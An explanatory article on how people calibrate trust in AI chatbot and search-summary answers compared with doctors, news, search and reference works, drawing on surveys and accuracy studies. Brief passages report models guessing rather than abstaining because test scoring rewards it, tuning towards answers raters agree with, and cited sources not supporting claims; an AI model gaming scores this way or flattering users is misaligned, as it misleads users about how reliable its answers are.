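# How people calibrate trust in AI answers compared with other information sources

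## What does well-calibrated trust in a source mean?

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a source and how reliable it is. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea for machines such as autopilots and factory controllers, and researchers now apply it to programs that answer questions. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts, which are users' questions or instructions. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an LLM that people question in conversation. An AI summary is an AI-written answer that a search engine shows above or instead of its list of links.

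People now ask AI systems many of the questions they used to take to teachers, textbooks, search engines, news outlets and social media. Those sources make mistakes too, so whether someone trusts AI answers too much depends on how strongly they believe the answers, how often the answers are right, and which ones are right.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's belief that a source's answers are likely to be right. Reliance is acting on an answer, such as by copying it into an essay or taking the dose it recommends. Trustworthiness is a property of the source and depends mostly on how often its answers are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* also distinguishes trust, as an attitude, from trustworthiness, as a property.

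Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what that is. Annette Baier's test is whether the trusted party can betray us. A broken alarm clock may disappoint the person who relied on it, but it hasn't betrayed them. By that standard, it is doubtful that anyone can trust a chatbot. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work builds on, defines trust less demandingly, as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. This definition fits machines as well as people. Philosophers also note that trust usually has three parts (A trusts B to do X), which applies to chatbots too. The question "Do you trust AI?" leaves out the task, even though a person can sensibly trust a chatbot to translate a menu and not to quote a court ruling.

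People can trust a system more than it deserves, or less. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the machines could have brought.

People can also rely on a source they don't trust, or avoid one they do. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about explanations written by people and by AI. The students believed that teaching assistants knew the subject, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They had a low opinion of AI's accuracy, but used it heavily. One called it "terrible at math", but said that at two in the morning it was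 "my only option". Eight volunteers describing their own habits cannot show how common this is, but their accounts do show that heavy use doesn't always mean strong belief. Lee and See note that an operator may also trust a machine but not have time to switch it on.

In practice, it matters which answers people act on. Overreliance means following answers that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting answers that are right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that measured these errors directly, and argue that trust scores can't replace such measurements. For example, someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time will do well on average and may report high trust, but hasn't shown any ability to tell good advice from bad.

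### How a chatbot produces an answer

Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that nobody labels the statements in that text as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Large models rarely make mistakes in spelling or closing brackets, because these follow regular patterns, but birthdays don't. The paper compares this to training a program on pet photos. With enough labelled pictures, the program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures will let it work out an animal's date of birth.

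When the model has no pattern to go on, it can still produce a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in its sources. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it was known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The paper also derives a lower limit on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

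Later training removes some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist largely because of how LLMs are tested. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. Counting only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

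Developers also tune models towards answers that human raters prefer, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The same paper reports a proof that every LLM will hallucinate on at least one possible input. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof counts any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, while OpenAI counts only confident falsehoods.

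Many chatbots can also search the web. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* describes a set-up in which the model may first output a search request instead of an answer. The model can then open pages, look for passages in them and refine the search before it writes a reply with links. It often consults more pages than it cites. In ChatGPT, either the model or the user can start a search, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, so ChatGPT may search the web for one question but not for a similar one.

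Even with web search, a model still writes its own answer and can cite a real source for a claim that the source does not support. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, checking whether each cited work existed as described and whether it supported the claim. On questions about scientific research, web search cut the rate of bad references from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, but the rate of claims that the source did not support fell only from 74% to 52%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of unsupported claims fell much more, from 84% to 30%. These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use because the questions were deliberately hard and newer models have since replaced both.

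A false answer from an LLM can read as well as a true one because the same process produces both, and LLMs learn to write fluently far more easily than they learn rare facts. The probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer is a reasonably good guide to the chance that the answer is right. But chatbots do not usually display that probability, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) points out, so users have to go by the wording.

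### The cues that readers use

Few readers check a source claim by claim. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes two ways of judging a source that psychologists distinguish. Readers can weigh the content itself, which is slow, or they can quickly apply a rule of thumb to cues around it, such as "I have heard of this newspaper". They take the quick route when they lack the motivation or the knowledge for the slow one, and people often ask a chatbot a question because they lack that knowledge.

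Liao and Sundar summarise earlier research on how people judge websites. B. J. Fogg surveyed 2,500 people and found 18 kinds of cue, including name recognition, the structure of the information and advertising. People mentioned the look of the site most often. Miriam Metzger and colleagues ran focus groups with 109 people, who mentioned reputation, recommendations from others, agreement between sites, and signs that a site was meant to sell something.

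A chatbot's answer has only some of the cues that readers use to judge other sources. It has no human author whose competence and honesty they can assess. The company's name works somewhat like a publisher's, but the same name appears on a cake recipe and an answer about tax, and normally nobody at the company has read the answer before the user does.

Track record remains a more usable cue, since regular users accumulate experience. To learn from it, however, they have to find out which past answers were wrong, and companies keep replacing the models. Agreement among sources is mostly hidden, because a single answer blends them, whereas a page of ten links lets a reader see that the sites disagree. Users can recover some of this information by asking elsewhere or by asking the same chatbot again. If it gives three different birthdays for the same person, it is guessing. Getting the same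 birthday three times is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can repeat its mistakes. In *HalluHard*, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first reply appeared again later in the conversation.

Readers can still see how a chatbot's answer looks, but appearance has lost most of its value as a guide to accuracy. Clumsy spelling or a shabby layout helped readers avoid some bad websites, whereas a chatbot's wrong answers are as tidy as its right ones. If the answer includes links, users who open them can also consider who wrote and published the sources.

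### Calibration and discrimination

To find out how well people judge AI answers, researchers ask them about one answer at a time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes one method, asking users how confident they are that the AI is right on a particular question. Steyvers and colleagues did this by showing people a question and an LLM's explanation and asking for the probability that the LLM's answer was correct. People tended to overestimate this probability.

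A person's confidence in answers can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely their confidence matches how often the answers are right. If someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they are 80% sure of are correct. Discrimination is the ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Sort the answers into groups by stated confidence. In each group, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are correct, ignoring which of the two is larger. Then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

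$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of groups, $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The terms $\text{conf}_m$ and $\text{acc}_m$ are the average confidence and the share of correct answers in group $m$. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

Suppose a user rates 100 answers from a chatbot as follows.

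| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 0.20 |

The user's calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17, even though their average confidence is 78% and 77 of the 100 answers are right. The averages hide this error because the user is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. With their signs kept, the two terms nearly cancel, leaving 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.01, which is the difference between 78% and 77%.

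The user also trusts the less accurate group of answers more. Steyvers and colleagues measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This user scores 0.47, counting ties as half. If the user acts on the 90% answers and double-checks the rest, they accept 15 wrong answers and find only 8 errors in 40 checks.

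Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, and good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. Someone who says "77%" to every one of these answers has a calibration error of zero but can't tell which ones to check. If they instead gave 60% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one, their calibration error would be large, at 0.42, but they could avoid every mistake by acting only on the answers rated 60%.

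Lee and See use "calibration" more coarsely, for the match between a person's trust in a whole system and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Surveys mostly measure trust at this coarser level, where averages can mislead in the same way. If the public's average trust in AI answers is 78% and 77% of the answers are right, the public might consist of careful judges, of people like the user in the table, or of one camp that believes nearly everything and another that believes very little. To tell these cases apart, researchers need each person's confidence in each answer and a record of which answers were right.

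## How much do people say they trust AI answers?

Nielsen (2025), who co-authors a yearly survey on AI and news, notes in *3 key findings from new report on generative AI use* that population surveys show whether people trust a source, but not whether they should.

Surveys differ widely on how much people trust AI. In one, 6% of people in the UK said they trust news from chatbots. In another, 76% of people who ask AI for advice said they trust the advice. AI ranks above the news media in some surveys and below them in others. Much of the variation comes from who answered and which replies the pollsters counted as trust.

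### Where AI ranks among other sources

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults, recruited through Prolific, an online platform whose members volunteer for studies. Each person rated their trust in six sources on two topics chosen at random from six, using a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". The sources were AI chatbots, an expert in the topic, friends and family, Google or another search engine, newspapers and television, and social media. People who had never used a chatbot answered too.

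| Topic | Trust LLMs at least somewhat | Trust LLMs very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 24% |
| Climate change | 70% | 24% |
| Legal matters | 69% | 19% |
| Health | 67% | 18% |
| Elections | 63% | 16% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% |

People said they trusted experts and online search more than LLMs on all six topics, and friends and family more on every topic except climate change. They trusted LLMs more than social media, newspapers and television on all six. Some of these comparisons are odd. For example, few people turn to television for advice about their marriage, so its low score on that topic may only mean that it isn't a source of such advice.

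The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism runs a much larger yearly survey, the Digital News Report. The 2026 edition polled 97,520 people, about 2,000 in each of 48 countries and territories. *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 37% trust most news most of the time, 22% trust news on social media and 20% trust news from AI chatbots. People rated search engines significantly higher than social media or chatbots for their answers to news queries. In the UK, 6% trusted news from chatbots, the lowest share of any country in the survey. That same winter, 63% of a different UK sample trusted LLMs at least somewhat about elections.

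In October 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,111 US adults to rate the accuracy of the health information sources they used (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*). Among people who get health information from doctors and other providers, 65% call it extremely or very accurate. The figure is 48% for users of major health websites such as WebMD, 18% for chatbot users and 7% for social media users. The chatbot figure comes from Healthcare Dive's report on the same survey.

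Pasquini and colleagues also break some of the ratings down by party. Among people who use news organisations for health information, 19% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans gave them a high rating, so their overall figure is almost certainly below the chatbots' 18%. Government health agencies rank above chatbots, with a high rating from 29% of the Democrats and 20% of the Republicans who use them. The American order for health is therefore much like the British one, with professionals at the top, followed by websites, chatbots, the news media and social media.

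Pew's *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults came across AI summaries at least sometimes in August 2026. The sample was 5,166 people, according to the newsletter Plainspoke (2026). Among people who had seen a summary, 58% had at least some trust in the information, but only 7% trusted it a lot (Inland News Today's reprint of Pew's article, 2026). Another 41% trusted it not too much or not at all.

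People may trust AI more inside a search engine than on its own. In the 2025 survey that Nielsen describes, AI answers in search had a better balance of trust to distrust than any standalone chatbot. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that people's reasons for trusting these answers included speed, convenience and the amount of information the AI draws together. Speed and convenience don't make an answer more likely to be right, and drawing on many sources can help only if the AI selects and reports them well.

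### Why the surveys disagree

The 20% in the Digital News Report mostly reflects the views of people who don't get news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the same report, found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week. If those are the users in the 44% figure, the average should be 0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% = 19.7%, very close to the published 20%. If half the public used chatbots for news and trust within each group stayed the same, the average would rise to about 30%.

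The users' 44% is higher than the 37% of all respondents who trust news overall, but this doesn't show that users trust chatbots more than journalists, because people who get news from chatbots are unusually keen on news of every kind. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of them as "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents, and trust in news has held up better among news lovers than in the whole population. A fair comparison would need a measure of the same users' trust in ordinary news.

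The highest figures come from surveys that count only people who use AI. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the UK and the US. Simon (2026), one of its authors, summarises the results in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. Among people who used AI for each task, 75% trusted its answers to factual questions, 76% trusted its advice and 72% trusted the news it gave them. These percentages leave out people who have avoided AI for these tasks, and probably many who tried it, disliked it and stopped.

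Even among people who use AI for news, one Reuters Institute survey found that 72% trusted it, while another found that 44% did. The two surveys covered different sets of countries. People may also judge answers they asked for more favorably than "news from AI chatbots" in general.

In the UK study, 93% of the sample had used an LLM at least once, so it included few non-users. About two thirds were weekly users. Enock and Margetts note that people on Prolific, where the sample came from, probably spend more time online than the general public. They cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC in which only 58% of people in the UK had used an LLM and 35% were weekly users. In the US, about half of adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

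This matters because use was by far the strongest predictor of trust in the UK study. Enock and Margetts describe weekly users as between 3.27 and 4.54 times "more likely" to trust LLMs than other people, depending on the topic. These numbers are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of trusting are the share of a group who trust divided by the share who don't:

$$\text{odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

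If 80% of one group and 50% of another trust LLMs, the odds of trust are 4 (80/20) and 1 (50/50), so the odds ratio is 4. But people in the first group are only 1.6 times as likely to trust LLMs (80/50).

For elections, the published odds ratio of 3.27 and the overall figure of 63% fit trust in LLMs of about 72% among weekly users and 44% among everyone else, so weekly users would again be about 1.6 times as likely to trust them. These shares are approximate because the study's model also adjusts for age, gender, education and politics. If those shares held but only 35% of the sample were weekly users, about 54% would trust LLMs on elections. The surplus of regular users on Prolific would therefore explain about 9 points of the 57-point gap between this study and the UK figure in the Digital News Report. Prolific members may also differ from the public in other ways.

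Some of the remaining gap could come from the subject. An LLM has to search the web to know about this morning's events, and people may reasonably trust it less for news than for settled facts. But users hardly make this distinction, as Simon's figures for news and for factual questions differ by only 3 points. The subject may matter more to people who haven't tried AI for news, who are the large majority. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults never get news this way and only 1% prefer it. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that just 8% of US adults were asking chatbots about the elections. When pollsters ask the whole public about AI and news or elections, most replies therefore come from people who have heard of using AI this way but haven't done it.

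Wording probably matters more. The UK health figure is 67% if "somewhat" counts as trust, and 18% if only "very much" does. In Pew's health survey, 18% of chatbot users call the information extremely or very accurate and a majority call it somewhat accurate, so counting both groups gives more than 68%. The close match is partly luck, since Pew asked only users, and asked about accuracy instead of trust. Still, someone who compared the British 67% with the American 18% would see a large national difference where there may be none. The figure for AI summaries is also either 58% or 7%, depending on which answers count as trust.

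Simon adds that many people have no clear or strong view on whether AI output is trustworthy. The UK scale had no middle option, so people without a view had to pick a side, and "somewhat" is an easy choice. The Digital News Report's question about news overall is harder to agree with, because it asks whether people trust most news most of the time.

The ranking also depends on how the other sources are named. "Newspapers and television" includes both the paper someone has read for 30 years and channels they dislike. The Reuters Institute found that trust in news overall fell to 37% in 2026, the lowest since the survey began measuring it in 2015, while trust in the most widely used individual outlets held up better. So people in the UK who rate LLMs above newspapers and television may still trust their own newspaper more than any chatbot.

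### Does use lead to trust, or trust to use?

The Digital News Report finds that chatbot use for news is higher in countries where more people trust chatbots, and that individuals who trust them are several times more likely to use them. Both links are weaker for social media. The Reuters Institute suggests that this is because people see news on social media while they are there for something else, but have to decide to ask a chatbot, which few would do if they expected a bad answer. If so, people trust chatbots before they start using them for news.

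But using AI could also lead people to trust it. Someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions a week without trouble has some reason to trust it more, although they may not notice every mistake. A liking for new technology may also lead people both to use AI and to trust it. In the UK study, weekly users scored 19 points higher than others on a 100-point scale of whether LLMs will do more good than harm. They were also much less likely to worry about the risks, so their trust in the answers may be part of a generally good opinion of the technology.

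AI summaries provide a partial test of whether people trust AI more as they see more of it, because search engines show them to people who haven't asked for them. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the share of US adults who often saw summaries rose from 45% to 59%, and trust among people who had seen one rose from 53% to 58%. Familiarity could explain the rise in trust, but the summaries may also have improved, and the people who had seen one in 2026 were not quite the same group as in 2025.

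The age figures fit less well with the idea that seeing AI summaries more often improves people's opinions of them. In 2026, 76% of adults under 30 often saw summaries, compared with 33% of those aged 65 and over. If the effect were strong, young adults should think much better of the summaries. Pew found no major differences by age in how useful people considered them, although the oldest group was less likely to call them extremely or very useful.

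In the UK study, older weekly users were less likely than younger ones to use LLMs for each of the five purposes in the survey, from practical tasks to role-play. But among people with the same level of use, each extra decade of age was associated with 12–14% higher odds of trusting LLMs about elections, legal matters and health. The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, however, found slightly more outright trust in AI search answers among younger adults, perhaps because they use AI more.

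None of these surveys can settle whether trust or use comes first, because each questions people at a single point in time. Researchers could test this by following the same people from before they first used a chatbot, or by giving access to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves later. The figures do show that some people use AI without fully trusting it. Haner reports that the share of US adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15% in a year. Of those who ever get news this way, 57% at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate.

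### Why people use sources they trust less

Most people who use AI for information trust it, but few use it because they think it is more reliable than the alternatives. In the *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, and 56% chose being able to interact with it in ordinary language. Only 21% said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. This is compatible with 75% trusting its factual answers, since a person can think a chatbot is usually right but a textbook is right more often.

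People's reasons for using chatbots vary with the task. Among those who use them for news, the Reuters Institute found that the most common reason was to get more depth or explanation (42%), just ahead of speed (39%). About a third wanted help with complicated stories, and a similar share wanted translations. Readers can't ask a newspaper article follow-up questions, so some of the appeal is unrelated to saving time.

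For health, speed and cost matter more. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) draws on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. Of all adults, 28% use chatbots to get health information quickly, 22% to get it at little or no cost, and 25% to work out what is causing their symptoms.

In Pew's earlier health survey, nearly half of the people who used chatbots for health information called them extremely or very convenient, while 18% called them highly accurate. Doctors and other providers did about as well on convenience, with 49% of their users calling them highly convenient. These averages don't separate out people who can't easily see a doctor. Americans without health insurance were more likely than others to turn to chatbots. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health* describes a poll by KFF,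 a health policy organisation, in which people said they did so because care was hard to reach or afford. For them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no advice at all, as it was for the student who found that AI was the only help available at two in the morning.

Using a less trusted source can be sensible. Suppose someone thinks a doctor would be right about a rash 95% of the time and a chatbot 85%. Seeing the doctor would cut their chance of a wrong answer by 10 percentage points. If a wrong answer would cost them about £50 in useless cream and discomfort, the extra accuracy is worth £5, which may not justify the trip. If a wrong answer could do £10,000 worth of harm, the extra accuracy is worth £1,000. Enock and Margetts similarly suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough over one they trust more but can't reach as easily.

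This reasoning fails if the person overestimates the chatbot's accuracy or doesn't realise that the rash is a symptom of something serious. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, many people said they treated AI search answers as a first pass before turning to other sources, and that they verified answers especially on high-stakes topics such as health or politics. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten US adults at least sometimes use search engines for news, and that many of them do so to verify a story or find out more about it. But a third of people who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot itself to assess how reliable a news source is.

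Checking is also less common than these replies might suggest. In an earlier KFF poll, about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a doctor or other health professional. Some probably had minor complaints that didn't need a doctor, and others may have been unable to afford one.

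## How accurate are AI answers next to other sources?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published error rates for AI answers ranging from 1% to more than 50%, partly because they count different things. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine, and it replies with ten statements, getting the dose right but one side effect wrong. Researchers could count the answer as correct, count 10% of the statements as false, or count the whole reply as containing an error.

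### Short factual questions

The simplest tests use questions with one agreed answer. For the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi put more than 4,000 hard factual questions to Google and had an AI model grade the AI Overviews, Google's AI summaries. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 85% were right in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. The grades covered only the question asked, so a summary that gave the right date but added a false detail would still count as correct.

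Google objected that the questions, which came from the SimpleQA test, include some with wrong official answers and don't resemble real searches. Oumi replied that on Google's own corrected version of the test, Google's models score within about 3 percentage points of their SimpleQA result. This reply addresses the wrong official answers but not the choice of questions. Many everyday searches are easier than SimpleQA, while others call for judgement and have no single right answer, so the 9% error rate may not apply to either.

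AI Overviews draw on web pages, but Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests what models know without searching the web. In April 2026 the best score on its test was 57%. By late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, although Artificial Analysis had updated the test by then. The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. The lowest is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. A model with that rate that got 70% of questions right would answer 1.2% of all questions wrongly (4% of the remaining 30%). A low rate doesn't prove wide knowledge, because a model can achieve one by declining almost everything it doesn't know. The small model LFM3-1.7B, for example, has a rate of 8%.

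Web search can reduce errors. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart of results for its 2025 models, shows a 3.7% error rate for GPT-5 in reasoning mode on FActScore, a test that asks for short biographies. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows a rate of 1.0% with web search on.

The same model made more errors on questions from real ChatGPT users, even with web search. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the model's claims were wrong, and 4.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. Each reply contained about 7.5 claims, so if errors had fallen at random, about 29% of replies would have contained one. Most errors must therefore have been minor or concentrated in a few replies. OpenAI was testing its own products and has since released newer ones.

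### Health questions

Longer answers can also fail by leaving something out. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. Doctors had already written a marking scheme for each question, listing what a good answer should include and, for many, what it should avoid. An AI model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers. In an earlier set of examples, its marks had matched doctors' marks slightly more closely than the doctors' marks matched each other.

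The results look very different depending on the measure:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 93.4% |
| Made a wrong or harmful claim that doctors had specifically warned against | 22.2% |
| Share of accuracy points earned | 54.2% |
| Share of completeness points earned | 21.6% |

The general check missed many errors. Some summaries passed it despite making a claim that doctors had warned against, such as advising blood tests every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. The 22.2% applies only to the 2,065 questions for which doctors had named such a claim. It amounts to about 460 summaries, or 13% of all those marked. The remaining summaries may contain errors that no doctor anticipated.

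Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the low accuracy score doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were false. The doctors had written their scoring scheme for somewhat longer chatbot replies, which also helps explain the low completeness score. The summaries did much better on emergencies, directing people to care with the right urgency 94.9% of the time.

### Factual errors and sourcing faults

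A statement can be true even if the page cited for it doesn't support it. In Oumi's February test, 91% of the summaries answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked 98,020 claims from AI Overviews on trending searches and found 11.0% unsupported. Most of the unsupported claims appeared in none of the cited pages, while 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page. The true unsupported share could be as low as about 5%, because the researchers didn't read cited social media pages. Neither figure is an error rate, since a claim can also match a page that is itself wrong.

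In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published the best-known audit of AI and news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact, according to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, from the broadcasters' trade association AIB, reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems.

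The audit found significant faults in 45% of AI answers about the news, but major accuracy problems in only 20%. Google's Gemini raised the overall figure considerably. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. The factual errors included ChatGPT naming Pope Francis as the current pope after his death.

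The judges in the EBU audit worked for organisations that compete with AI for readers, and developers have since replaced the tested models. The BBC had found more problems in a smaller study in February 2025, so the assistants may already have been improving. The EBU (2025) wanted to repeat the audit regularly, but it does not appear to have published another round.

More recently, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Many of the answers were reliable. The chatbots did worse on rules or figures that had changed, and on rules that differ between the four nations of the UK, which several chatbots described as if they applied everywhere. None repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But when Full Fact (2026) asked about faked content and false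 claims then circulating online, several chatbots gave misinformation, in some cases even after the charity had published a correction.

### Search results, reference works and nurses

Search results are hard to give an error rate because a page of links has no single answer to check. Xu and colleagues instead compared the credibility of the websites, on a 0-to-1 scale that combines expert and public ratings. Sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73. All links on the first page of search results averaged 0.62, but the top three averaged 0.75. Half of all first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the links in AI Overviews.

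For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's top five results scored slightly higher than the sources cited by AI Overviews on four of six quality measures. The top results came more often from universities, hospitals and governments, while AI Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD. Together the two studies suggest that the first few links are at least as good as the AI's sources, and that links further down are worse. Neither study checked the accuracy of the ordinary search results, so they can't show whether search or AI leads to more correct answers.

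Wikipedia's accuracy is easier to check. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to review 42 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found about four inaccuracies per article in Wikipedia and three in *Britannica*, counting omissions and misleading statements. But there is no good way to convert these counts into a share of wrong answers. Textbooks have the same problem, and they cover only the questions their writers chose. The accuracy of social media depends heavily on whom a person follows.

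*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares how well nurses and two older AI models, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3, judged how urgently the same children needed care.

| Complaint | Nurses | ChatGPT 4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 53% | 68% | 59% |
| Cough | 48% | 76% | 36% |
| Sore throat | 57% | 81% | 34% |
| Breathing difficulty | 42% | 94% | 68% |

ChatGPT was more accurate than the nurses on all four complaints, but Grok was much less accurate than the nurses on two. Neither model could examine a child or notice that one looked unwell. They relied on information that people had already collected, and a parent using a chatbot at home has to collect it alone.

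### From test scores to real use

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared AI models with the sources people normally use for medical questions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out. The researchers gave these to 1,298 adults in the UK, who had to name any medical conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service website.

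| | Models alone | People using a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Over 40% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference |

The control group's figure for conditions comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Bean and colleagues found that the control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which would mean that at most about 48% of the control group named one. People therefore did better with ordinary sources than with chatbots, even though the models could name a relevant condition almost every time on their own.

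When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In transcripts of their conversations with participants, this fell to about 69%. Participants named a relevant condition in under 35% of their final answers, so more of the models' advantage disappeared after they had already mentioned one.

Part of the problem was what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information. Small differences in wording could also change the advice people got. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. According to Science News, one wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and was correctly advised to seek emergency care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and was advised that it might be a migraine and to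 rest in a dark room.

People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39% were correct, which is little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

A medical test avoids both problems, because its author has already chosen the facts that matter and the model's own answer is scored. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and a well-prepared case, which doctors close by asking questions. The paper cites a 1975 study by Hampton and colleagues in which doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the patient's history, matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients (83%). This figure isn't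 directly comparable to the models' 95%, because the doctors had to get the history from real patients.

The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and current ones know more. But the models in the trial already scored 95% for naming conditions, so any large improvement would have to come from better conversations. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of 802 US adults, is somewhat encouraging. A chatbot that followed set steps, including gathering background, prepared people for a doctor's appointment better than a plain chatbot built on the same LLM. The study didn't test whether people reached the right diagnosis.

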